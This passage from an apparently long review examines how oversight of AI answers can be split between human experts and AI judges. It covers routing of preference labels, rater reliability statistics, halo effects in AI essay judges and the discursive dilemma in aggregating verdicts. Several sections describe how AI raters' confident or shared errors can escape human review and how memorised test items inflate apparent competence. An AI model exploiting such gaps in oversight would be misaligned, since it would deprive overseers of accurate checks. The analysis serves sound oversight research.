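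Daniels-Koch and Freedman created four synthetic teachers, which were formulas and not people, and used their preferences to train simulated robots on two tasks. They compared choosing a teacher at random with always choosing the one with the highest β for the pair. These are the average final scores over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Task | Random teacher | Most reliable teacher |
|---|---|---|
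| Making a two-legged figure walk | 259 ± 186 | 890 ± 95 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 396 ± 338 | 756 ± 334 |

The gain in walking is far larger than the variation between runs. The gain in balancing could easily be due to chance, since each method had only five runs and their scores varied widely.

Some pairs of answers are outside every teacher's field. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call these inter-domain queries. In the ibuprofen example, the pharmacist can say which dose is right and the editor can say which tone is better. But if one answer has the right dose and a cold tone, and the other has a slightly wrong dose and a kind tone, neither the pharmacist nor the editor is an expert on which answer is better overall, so choosing the more reliable teacher helps little.

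One remedy is to ask only about pairs that resemble each other, which are more likely to fall within somebody's field. Together with choosing the best teacher, this raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because the system learned little from very similar pairs. A mixed method, which also favoured pairs the system was unsure about, scored 939 and 794. However, the trained reward model will still score both ibuprofen answers even if raters are never asked to compare them, so it will rank a cold, correct answer against a kind, slightly wrong one without any reliable judgment to base the ranking on.

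The experiment also gave the system each teacher's true reliability on every pair, which no developer has. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that always picking the best teacher is not feasible with real people.

Sending each item to whoever is likelier to be right may not be the right aim either. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a less reliable teacher can be more informative. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5. A perfect teacher always picks A, just as it would if the gap were 2, so the system cannot learn the size of the gap from its answers. A less reliable teacher, with a β of 1, picks A 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2. With enough of these answers, the system can tell a slight improvement from a large one, which it must do to trade one quality against another.

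This argument applies to training a reward model, where the size of the difference matters. It gives no reason to ask a less reliable rater whether a particular dose is safe to release. It also assumes that people make mistakes in the way the formula describes, and that their error rates are available to the system.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) shows how a system can estimate each teacher's reliability from the teacher's preferences instead of having to know it in advance. The system also decides whether asking anyone is worthwhile. In one simulation, a system recommends academic conferences to a student. Each day it either makes a recommendation or spends the day asking one of three professors, whose judgment ranges from random to excellent. A system that chose which professor to ask consistently earned more reward than one assigned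 a professor at random.

In all of this work, the teachers want the same things and differ only in how well they judge them, so the rule gives no guidance on questions of taste.

### Sending preference labels to people or to AI

Developers have a strong financial reason to use routing when they collect preferences for training, because AI labels cost much less than human labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between the two answers in every pair, then looked for the choices it had probably got wrong.

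To find them, the researchers trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and checked which labels it failed to reproduce. If the reward model scores two answers almost equally, or scores the one GPT-4o rejected higher, the label goes against the general pattern and is more likely to be wrong. The researchers reversed the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly and sent the next most doubtful ones to people. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels, each counted several times, and the AI labels that seemed reliable. They repeated this process for several rounds.

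On a set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, accuracy at predicting human choices rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels for only 6% of the data. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with human labels for 7%. Choosing which pairs people labeled, rather than picking the same number at random, made the gain in accuracy per human label 15.9 times as large on the first set and 5.3 times as large on the second.

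Chatbots trained on these mixed labels did slightly better than those trained entirely on human labels. On the first set, they beat a common baseline in 58.1% of comparisons, while the chatbots trained on human labels beat it in 55.7%. On the second set, the figures were 62.3% and 60.2%. Xu and colleagues suggest their method removed some of the noise in the human labels. However, the margins are small, and another AI model judged the comparisons.

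The method is good at finding labels that break a pattern, so it could miss systematic mistakes. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn to prefer it too, and the wrong labels will look safe. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the safest-looking labels, less than 0.1% of the data. That check would probably reveal if GPT-4o had completely misunderstood the task, but it might miss a bias that affects one label in twenty.

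Each of these labels is also an overall preference. Whoever receives the pair of ibuprofen answers decides how to weigh dose, safety and tone, so routing preferences doesn't divide the judgment any more than the DeepMind study did.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, come somewhat closer to using specialists, but only among AI judges. They use a small set of labelled examples to estimate how much each judge would add to the judges already in use. If a judge adds nothing, they drop it. If it helps on all kinds of item, they use it on every item, and if it helps only on certain kinds, they use it only for those. A fairly accurate judge can add nothing if it makes the same errors as one already on the panel.

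The results depended on the task. On LLMBar, a test of preferences that includes several kinds of deliberately misleading pairs, routing was right 73.3% of the time with an average of 3.5 judges per item. The best single judge scored 68.2% and a panel of all seven 66.9%. On two other tests, one of preferences between chatbots and one of summaries, the method selected only the best judge, so it gained nothing. On mathematics problems, the whole panel was more accurate than routing. LLMBar also suits routing unusually well because each pair is labeled by kind. A message from a user with back pain has no such label, so a developer would first need a reliable way to sort messages.

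Experts can also influence items they never see. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts look at cases on which AI raters disagree and use them to improve the written instructions that all the raters follow. One expert decision can then affect many later cases, and other people can read and challenge the instructions. The expert's job becomes writing rules instead of judging single items, much like the job of experts who write rubrics.

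### When confidence misleads

All these methods depend on knowing when a rater is likely to be wrong, and an AI rater's confidence can be a poor guide. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by how often the AI agreed with itself over many attempts. If the AI has learned a false claim about a drug, it may repeat that claim in every attempt. Its measured confidence will then be high, and the error will never reach a person.

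Asking other AI raters to check a label may not help if they share the mistake. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a system which treats repeated approvals as independent evidence can assign near-certainty to a wrong label. Their method tracks two explanations for agreement: the label is right, or it is wrong but favored by a shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers. It then decides whether to accept the label, have someone inspect it again, get a new label or send the case for a final decision. Where bias made inspections unreliable, tracking the two explanations together reduced expected costs by an average of 4.65% compared with estimating correctness and bias separately, a modest gain for a considerably more complicated system.

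Confidence can also be accurate on average but misleading after routing. Suppose an AI judge scores long medical answers too high and long answers about code too low by the same amount. The two errors cancel out in a mixed test, so the judge looks unbiased. If a developer then uses it mostly for medicine, its scores will be too high on average. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such biases when choosing which pairs to label. In tests with 17 AI judges on people's votes between chatbots, this reduced the estimated loss from training on imperfect labels by 29.1%, compared with a similar method that ignored the biases when choosing pairs.

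Overconfidence in the AI is hard to correct because routing determines which of its answers get checked. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a system that learns whether an AI answer was correct only if it sends that answer to an expert. If early results make the AI look better than it is, the system stops sending the AI's answers for review and never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate.

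Their solution is to start with a pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy and trust the AI only as evidence builds up. Suppose the system will handle 50,000 questions, and experts find that 90% of the answers they review at some confidence level are correct. The system's estimate would be about 16% after 10 reviews, 68% after 100, and 84% after 1,000. If the system requires 80% accuracy, it will need about 360 reviews before it lets these answers through. This is safe but expensive, and it works only if the AI's reliability stays the same. A company that replaces its AI model every few months would have to keep starting again.

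Routing may also make human raters less skilled. The raters in the DeepMind study improved greatly with practice, but as AI raters get better, people will judge fewer items, even though those items will be the hardest ones. Jain and colleagues measured the gain from practice but not what happens when practice stops. Sending people a random sample of the items on which the AI is confident would give them practice and expose some of the AI's confident mistakes, but it would cost some of the money that routing saves.

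### Who sets the threshold

Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it gave close to the highest accuracy. Accuracy counts all mistakes as equally bad, so an overseer who cared mainly about dangerous errors would want a different threshold, and perhaps a separate one for approvals.

Saketos and colleagues show how the right threshold follows from costs. If experts are always right, the system should send an answer to them when

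P(AI is right) < 1 − (cost of one more review / cost of a wrong answer)

If the harm from a wrong answer is five times the burden of a review, the threshold is 80%. If it is 100 times the burden, the threshold is 99%. The burden of a review includes the delay to other items in the queue, so the threshold falls when experts are busy. A queue that doubled the burden would lower the 80% threshold to 60%. An ibuprofen answer that would go to the pharmacist on a quiet morning might go straight to the user on a busy afternoon.

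The formula gives a precise result only after someone has decided how bad a wrong answer is. That is a judgment about acceptable risk, which can't be derived from the AI's confidence or the pharmacist's record. Whoever makes it decides how many items people will see, and so how much authority the human raters have. A company that pays for every review but bears little of the harm from a bad answer has a financial reason to understate that harm.

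## Does competence differ from part to part?

Routing and specialists are both useful only if different raters are most accurate on different parts. Suppose the pharmacist is right about the dose 95% of the time, about safety 85% and about tone 80%, while the editor is right 75%, 70% and 65% of the time. The pharmacist is more accurate on all three, so giving any of them to the editor would lower accuracy. If the editor were instead right about tone 90% of the time, having the editor judge tone would raise the chance of getting all three parts right from 65% to 73%, assuming independent errors.

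Dividing authority makes sense only if different raters are most accurate on different parts. Showing that raters judge tone less accurately than doses doesn't establish this, since tone may be harder for everyone. Among online workers who guessed athletes' ages, different workers were most accurate on different parts, but they knew different sports, so the result supports dividing by subject. A developer who divides by sub-question needs studies that compare raters on several aspects of the same text.

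### Who can judge empathy?

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, made such a comparison with 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a crowd of online workers and three AI models rated the replies on 21 sub-components of empathy. No answer key exists for these, so the researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

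κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters each approve 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Actual agreement of 91% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.5. The researchers used a version of kappa that counts a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

The experts' median kappa with one another was 0.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI model in the main analysis, reached 0.60 with the experts' median rating, and the crowd reached 0.33. The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 sub-components. These six show how much the results varied:

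| What raters judged | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

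Gemini was closer to the experts than the crowd was on all but three sub-components: warmth, relevance and fluency. Each figure is based on only 50 conversations, so some of those exceptions may be due to chance. A developer choosing between Gemini and the crowd would have little reason to divide the work. But the experts were clearly better at spotting dismissive replies. They thought a reply saying that "we all wish things were different" dismissed the person's feelings, while individual crowd workers thought it was validating, was encouraging or showed understanding.

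This study measures competence by agreement with three experts, who also co-wrote the paper. Gemini had an advantage because its instructions included examples that the experts had scored. The result changes if the standard is instead the ratings of the people who had sought support. In one set of conversations, the crowd matched those ratings better than the experts did on six of the nine sub-components, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the support seekers agreed because both rated generously. Still, a person's own rating is hard to dismiss when the question is whether a reply made them feel heard.

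Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, compared similar groups on emotional support written by GPT-5.6. Raters looked for soothing, for reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and for endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of events or of who was to blame). The reference standard was a pair of clinically trained raters, and the researchers counted a behaviour as present or absent only where both agreed. About three lay raters judged each response, and the majority decided:

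| Behaviour | Found when present | Correctly judged absent | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 72.5% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 73.5% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 73% |

Chi and colleagues call the 60% a blind spot. The averages suggest that lay raters were about equally good at all three tasks but made different mistakes, reporting soothing too often and endorsing too rarely. Missing cases of endorsing still matters if that is the behaviour that does harm, although an overseer could partly correct for this by acting when even one lay rater reports it. The 60% also comes from only 30 cases. Two AI judges agreed with the clinically trained raters more closely than the lay raters did on all three behaviours, so here too the same kind of rater did better on every task.

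### Facts and delivery

A common proposal is to let AI check facts and leave tone to people. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that seem to support it. Its researchers wrote rubrics for 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, and scored one AI response to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then applied the same rubrics. Its scores correlated with the researchers' at 0.96 on factual criteria, 0.78 on delivery criteria such as tone and simplicity, and 0.85 overall.

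The factual task was made easier by a rubric that already contained the facts. One criterion gave five points for stating that certain tools disguise traffic on Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Gemini only had to check whether the response included that statement, not whether it was true. The researchers wrote separate factual criteria for each question but used the same delivery criteria for all of them, so the gap may reflect how specific the criteria were. They also adjusted Gemini's instructions until its correlation with their scores stopped improving, which probably inflated both figures.

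Meiklejohn and colleagues say that both Gemini and the researchers may have applied the delivery criteria inconsistently. If two researchers working separately would also reach only 0.78, Gemini is doing as well as could be expected. The study had no other kind of rater, so it gives no evidence that someone else should judge delivery.

The same pattern appears in medicine. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three AI judges checked 1,200 responses for several kinds of risk. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.70 for how a response expressed a dose, 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medicines, which usually include blood thinners. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), agreement between people and AI judges was 0.74 to 0.86 on safety measures and 0.17 to 0.57 on aspects of empathy. Human raters also find visible features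 easier. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), their agreement was 0.82 on whether a response named a specific source of help and 0.64 on whether it directly recognised the danger.

These results show that some questions are harder to judge consistently, but not that raters have different strengths. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing the latter in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They translated AI responses into five languages and checked whether each of six AI judges gave the same verdicts on the translations. When judging whether a response explained its decision, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more consistent than Llama 3.3 on automated decisions and advice in fields such as finance (0.97 to 0.77), but Llama was more consistent on violence and other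 overt harms (0.99 to 0.20).

However, a consistent judge can be useless. GPT-4o mini gave the same safety verdict on every piece of advice in every language, so a developer could not use its verdicts to tell which advice was safe.

### How much expertise is enough?

A developer who decides to hire experts must still decide how specialised they should be. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied this with long AI-written reports on computer science. As near-experts, four annotators judged reports on 20 existing questions close to their own fields. As deep experts, five annotators wrote 25 questions on topics they knew intimately and judged the answers. An AI judge scored the same reports, and the researchers measured how often it and the annotators ranked a pair of reports the same way:

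| Measure | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of the necessary points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Claims that have full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 66.7% | 58.7% |

Expertise seems to have changed judgments of relevance and of whether claims had enough support, while barely affecting the other two. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know a literature well expect more support for each claim. But with only 60 pairs of reports in one condition and 75 in the other, gaps of 10 or 11 points could easily be chance. The questions also differed between the conditions.

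The AI judge resembled near-experts more than deep experts on the average of the four measures. When the researchers showed annotators its verdicts on relevance, near-experts were more likely to switch to the AI's view, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. If deep experts are right where they differ from the AI, a developer who tests an AI judge against near-experts will overestimate it. The study measured only agreement, so it can't show whether they are right. Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for detailed content and near-experts for predicting what a general reader would think.

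### When experts disagree with one another

Measuring raters against experts works badly if the experts disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After 90 minutes of training, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Reliability, roughly the share of variation in the scores that came from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40.

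Reliability was lowest on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Of the 170 responses that Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave 163 a 2. In interviews, Expert C said a high score required the response to tell the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, so averaging a 4 and a 2 to get a 3 would match neither expert's standard.

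The psychiatrists also disagreed more about dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from the average by 0.60 points on responses that might encourage suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on responses about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues trace the disagreements to different clinical priorities. Expert A put avoiding harm first, Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and Expert C emphasised cultural context.

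Psychiatrists can agree closely on a narrower question. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used a written four-level scale to rate suicide risk in online posts, and every pair had a kappa above 0.93. They rated only 20 posts, however, and were judging a person's risk, not whether an AI had responded well. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who judged the safety of AI conversations about suicide, after training and with a structured rubric. AI judges agreed with the clinicians about as well, partly because the designers had narrowed the questions. So the low figures in Jafari and colleagues' study are not inevitable, even on this subject.

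Raters can agree well on average and still disagree seriously in some cases. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the study that tested the VERA-MH rubric on people, recorded 232 disagreements between clinicians and an AI judge. The most common kind, about a fifth of the total, was the AI seeing high potential for harm where the clinician saw best practice. The AI judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) were instead more lenient about medical safety than two independent clinicians, whose kappa with each other was only 0.47.

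Experts may also be unable to explain their standards fully. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small AI model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. The model matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Giving it the experts' stated criteria in addition to their backgrounds lowered its accuracy for seven of the nine. Some of the mismatch comes from the model, since random guessing on a ten-point scale would match about 10% of scores. The experts were also inconsistent. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point.

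### Safety ratings across demographic groups

Raters without professional training also disagree about safety in systematic ways. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) collected 630 people's ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images. The raters were balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Five raters with training in safety policy had already judged each image.

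For about a quarter of the images, most trained raters said the image was safe but the diverse raters said it wasn't. The two groups disagreed most about stereotypes and other bias. With violence, the trained raters often saw a problem where the diverse raters did not. Neither group was consistently stricter, and each may notice harms that the other misses. This much disagreement is not typical, though, because the researchers deliberately favoured images that had already divided the trained raters.

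The differences between demographic groups were small on average. A woman would give a higher harm score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference, and a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57. The figure was 0.503 between the youngest and oldest groups. Differences were larger for particular kinds of image. In simulations for *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that other groups had marked safe, while age made little difference to ratings of violent or sexual images.

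Small panels can hide this disagreement. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had 40 people rate each of 990 chatbot conversations. On about a quarter of them, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 votes. If 22 of the 40 say "unsafe", a majority of a random panel of three will say so only 58% of the time. A developer who used such a panel would see a clear majority and might never learn that another panel would have decided the opposite.

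### Error or legitimate difference

Disagreement can mean that some raters are wrong. The remedy is then to find better raters, train them, write clearer questions or average more scores. If one rater's reliability is r, and the disagreement is random, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For all eight factors together, Jafari and colleagues found a reliability of 0.269 for one psychiatrist's ratings. Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises this to 0.52, and averaging ten would raise it to 0.79. Even on the AI's limits, where the reliability of one psychiatrist's ratings was 0.087, averaging a hundred would raise it to 0.91.

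Disagreement can also mean that raters hold different but reasonable standards. Averaging the ratings of a hundred psychiatrists would then produce a very stable compromise that few of them might support, and recruiting more people like Expert C would shift that compromise. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) makes a similar argument about the public: disagreement that looks like noise may be a safety warning from people the majority outvotes. On this reading, the remedy is representation, which means deciding whose standards should count and making sure those people take part.

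Both explanations probably account for some of the disagreement, and a developer can try to separate them, for example by asking the same people again. In Aroyo and colleagues' study, 19 raters took part in both rounds, which were four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Such reversals look more like carelessness or uncertainty than a settled point of view, though people can also change their minds for good reasons.

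Another method is to split the question. Anyone can check whether a response says it comes from an AI, and Experts A and C would presumably agree about that. They disagree about whether it must say so, which no test of accuracy can settle.

Authority over such standards, like authority over how much risk a user may take, needs a basis other than competence, such as a policy that the people affected helped write. The demographic studies don't provide that basis. Rastogi and colleagues warn that their data cannot show which groups should rate which content, and they add that the people a harm affects should have a say whether or not they give higher harm scores.

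### Measuring competence before assigning authority

Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each factor before deciding how to combine scores. This shows which questions need rewriting or a policy decision, but not which rater is best, because raters who agree can all be wrong.

For questions with correct answers, a developer could take sound AI answers and plant one fault in each, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. Every candidate rater, human or AI, would judge every part of a mix of sound and faulty answers. The developer should record missed faults and false alarms separately. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test should also include real failures that experts have investigated thoroughly.

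A developer who relies on small tests will often pick the wrong specialist. If two raters are right 90% and 85% of the time and each judges 100 items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.7 points, almost as large as the gap. With 350 items each, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points. The developer needs that many items for each sub-question, which is affordable if the rater is an AI but expensive if the rater is a doctor.

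The results also go out of date. For an AI rater, they strictly apply only until someone changes the model, its instructions or the rubric. A new model can perform much the same overall but differently on one part, so a developer who checks only the overall figure after an upgrade could miss the change. When Hwang and colleagues repeated their main analysis with several AI judges, overall scores matched the experts' preferences 51% to 57% of the time. Relevance scores alone matched them 24% to 41% of the time, and the model with the highest overall match had the lowest match for relevance.

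The AI judges in the empathy study date from 2024 and 2025, so its finding that experts were much better than AI at spotting dismissive replies may no longer hold. The finding that AI was close to the experts on most other parts is less likely to have reversed. Human raters also change, though more slowly, as when the fact-checkers improved with practice. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that menus and platform features change quickly, so a rubric may later treat outdated advice as correct.

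It would be sensible to keep a private set of test items, run it on every new AI rater before giving it authority, and retest people perhaps once or twice a year. Privacy matters because a model that has seen the answers in training will look more competent than it is.

### The comparison that would settle the point

None of these studies had the same raters judge every sub-question against a standard independent of the groups being compared. Chi and colleagues came closest. They had lay raters, clinically trained raters and AI judges score the same responses on three behaviours, but the clinically trained raters supplied the reference answers, so neither of the other groups could have outperformed them.

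A decisive study would ask pharmacists, doctors, editors, ordinary users and current AI models to judge the dose, safety and tone of several hundred answers about medicines. Researchers could check the dose judgments against reference works. For safety, they could use planted omissions and real cases in which they know what happened to the patient, and leave out questions about acceptable risk. For tone, they could ask people with back pain whether they found the answer clear and calm. If pharmacists judged dose best, doctors safety and editors tone, by more than chance would explain and on new answers, there would be a strong case for dividing oversight among specialists. If one AI model judged all three best, developers would have little reason to divide authority on grounds of competence, even if the model's accuracy varied greatly from part to part.

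## Can the parts be judged separately?

Dividing authority between pharmacists and doctors could go wrong even if pharmacists are the best judges of doses and doctors the best judges of safety. First, a rater's opinion of an answer's tone can influence their verdict on the dose. This is a psychological problem that careful procedures can reduce. Second, the answers to different sub-questions can depend on one another logically. Skill doesn't remove this dependence, which can lead a group of careful specialists to release an answer that every one of them would withhold.

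### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. When army officers rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, the ratings were more strongly correlated than Thorndike believed the qualities themselves were. Ratings of physique and intelligence, for example, had an average correlation of 0.31. Thorndike concluded that the officers formed a general impression of each man and let it influence every rating.

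Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson demonstrated the halo effect in a 1977 experiment. Students watched one of two interviews with the same lecturer, who was warm in one and cold in the other. His appearance and accent were the same in both, but students who saw the warm interview found them appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating.

The halo effect does the most harm when an answer has several faults. Suppose a rater misses 10% of wrong doses and 10% of inadequate warnings, and an answer has both faults. If the two verdicts are independent, the rater approves both parts 1% of the time. If both verdicts follow from one general impression, the rater approves both 10% of the time, so the second verdict adds no protection, although the developer thinks it is a separate check.

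Correlated ratings don't prove a halo effect, however. An AI system that is careful about doses is probably careful about warnings too, so even a perfect rater's scores for accuracy and safety would tend to rise and fall together. The best way to tell the difference is an experiment that changes one quality and keeps the rest the same. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used this design to test 20 language models for 30 biases. Each test gave a model nearly the same decision twice, with a difference chosen to trigger the bias, and every bias appeared in at least some models. A test for the halo effect could use two answers about ibuprofen with identical facts, one warm and one cold. If a judge accepted the dose more often in the warm answer, the tone would be the cause.

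Comparing raters can also help. Suppose the doctor's accuracy scores correlate at 0.7 with the doctor's own safety scores, but at only 0.4 with the pharmacist's. If the two raters are equally reliable, real differences between the answers explain the 0.4. The extra 0.3 comes from the doctor, most likely from a general impression of each answer.

### An audit of AI essay judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo with a statistical model. Twelve AI judges from four companies scored 2,377 essays, of which 977 were practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and 1,400 were in English. The Brazilian essays receive up to 200 points for each of five competencies. In the model, the chance of a score k compared with the score just below it depends on

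ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

where θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ an adjustment for repeated scoring, and τ_k the difficulty of reaching score k.

The model predicts a score for each judge, essay and competency, and Sunkavalli subtracts the prediction from the actual score. If judges who score an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tend to score it higher than predicted on argument, the differences for those two competencies are correlated. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average of these correlations over all pairs of competencies.

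Each judge's raw scores on different competencies had an average correlation between 0.48 and 0.79, but Sunkavalli attributes most of this to real differences in ability between writers. After subtracting the statistical model's predictions, the average correlation was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for two Claude Sonnet models to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. This is still not a pure measure of halo, because the statistical model gives each essay a single level of quality. An essay that is strong in both grammar and vocabulary but weak in argument would also produce correlated differences.

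Sunkavalli had planned to test whether AI judges show more halo than trained people. At first they seemed to, because their average of 0.264 exceeded the human average of 0.148 by slightly more than the 0.10 that the plan required. But the AI judges had scored the Brazilian essays, while the people had scored English essays on different qualities. When AI judges scored the same English essays on the same qualities as the people, the result reversed:

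| English essays | Halo of AI judges | Median AI judge | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed more halo than the more affected human rater on either set. That doesn't mean AI judges are less prone to halo than people, because the same human raters had halo scores of only 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included human ratings alone. One likely reason their scores rose is that, with many AI judges in the model, the estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the AI judges' opinions. A person who rates the whole essay higher or lower than they do will then be above or below the prediction on every quality, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and admits that a different first result might not have prompted the second comparison.

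Sunkavalli also tested a remedy by having six of the cheaper AI judges score 125 essays with a separate request for each competency. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with declines for five of the six judges. This test was not part of the original plan, and it measured only halo, not accuracy. The remedy also takes five requests per essay instead of one.

The same model answered all five requests, so this is evidence for asking separate questions but doesn't show whether separate raters would help. Some halo may have remained because each request still contained the whole essay. A developer could hide whatever a rater doesn't need. A pharmacist can check the 1,200 milligrams from a list of the claims, without seeing the answer's warm tone. Hiding the tone works less well for the doctor, because whether a warning is adequate depends partly on how it reads.

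Using a different AI judge for each part would prevent a single impression from affecting all the scores, but some judges score more harshly than others. Sunkavalli's twelve judges had similar correlations with human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it, on a scale of 1,000. That 219-point gap is about 44 points per competency, more than a full 40-point step on the scale. If a harsh model judged safety and a lenient one judged tone, most answers would seem better in tone than in safety. A rule requiring the same minimum score on both would then be much stricter about safety than the developer intended.

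Developers can partly correct for this by comparing each judge with human scores. Adjusting for the average difference on 100 essays reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160. But a developer would have to repeat the adjustment after every upgrade. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by an average of 133 points.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Even if raters judge every part on its merits, their combined verdicts may be inconsistent. *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2012) traces the problem to a 1986 example by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. So a majority accepts each point, but a majority also finds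 the defendant not liable.

Philosophers call the general problem the discursive dilemma: majorities can accept claims that contradict one another even though each person's opinions are consistent. The earlier case in which the pharmacist doubted only the dose and the doctor only the safety was an example. The same thing can happen when one of the questions is about what would follow from another:

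| | Is the dose correct? | If the dose is correct, is the answer fit for release? | Is the answer fit for release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Editor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The doctor thinks the dose is right but the warning is too weak. The editor thinks the warning is good enough but misremembers the limit. Each person's opinions are consistent, but the majority's three verdicts cannot all be true.

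This kind of contradiction takes at least three majorities. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who would have to hold both contradictory opinions, but with three majorities there may be no one who belongs to all three. The dilemma can therefore arise whenever three or more claims can't all be true but would be consistent if any one of them were dropped.

A different voting rule won't necessarily help. List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule can have all four of these properties if the group judges two basic claims and a third that joins them with "and", "or" or "if":

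- It works for every combination of consistent individual opinions.
- It always gives a complete and consistent set of verdicts.
- It decides each claim only from the votes on that claim, and treats all claims alike.
- It counts everyone equally.

Giving up one of these properties avoids the dilemma but creates other problems. List notes that, in the example above, a group could require support from more than two thirds of its members to accept a claim. Its verdicts would never contradict one another, but it would often reach no verdict. Majority voting also avoids the dilemma if the raters can be arranged in a line so that, for every claim, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents are on the other. The middle rater of an odd-numbered group then belongs to every majority, so the group's verdicts match that rater's. However, nobody can guarantee that raters' disagreements will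 follow this pattern.

List's specialist procedure keeps the group's verdicts consistent with one another, but those verdicts can still conflict with the members' opinions of the whole answer.

### A release that every rater opposes

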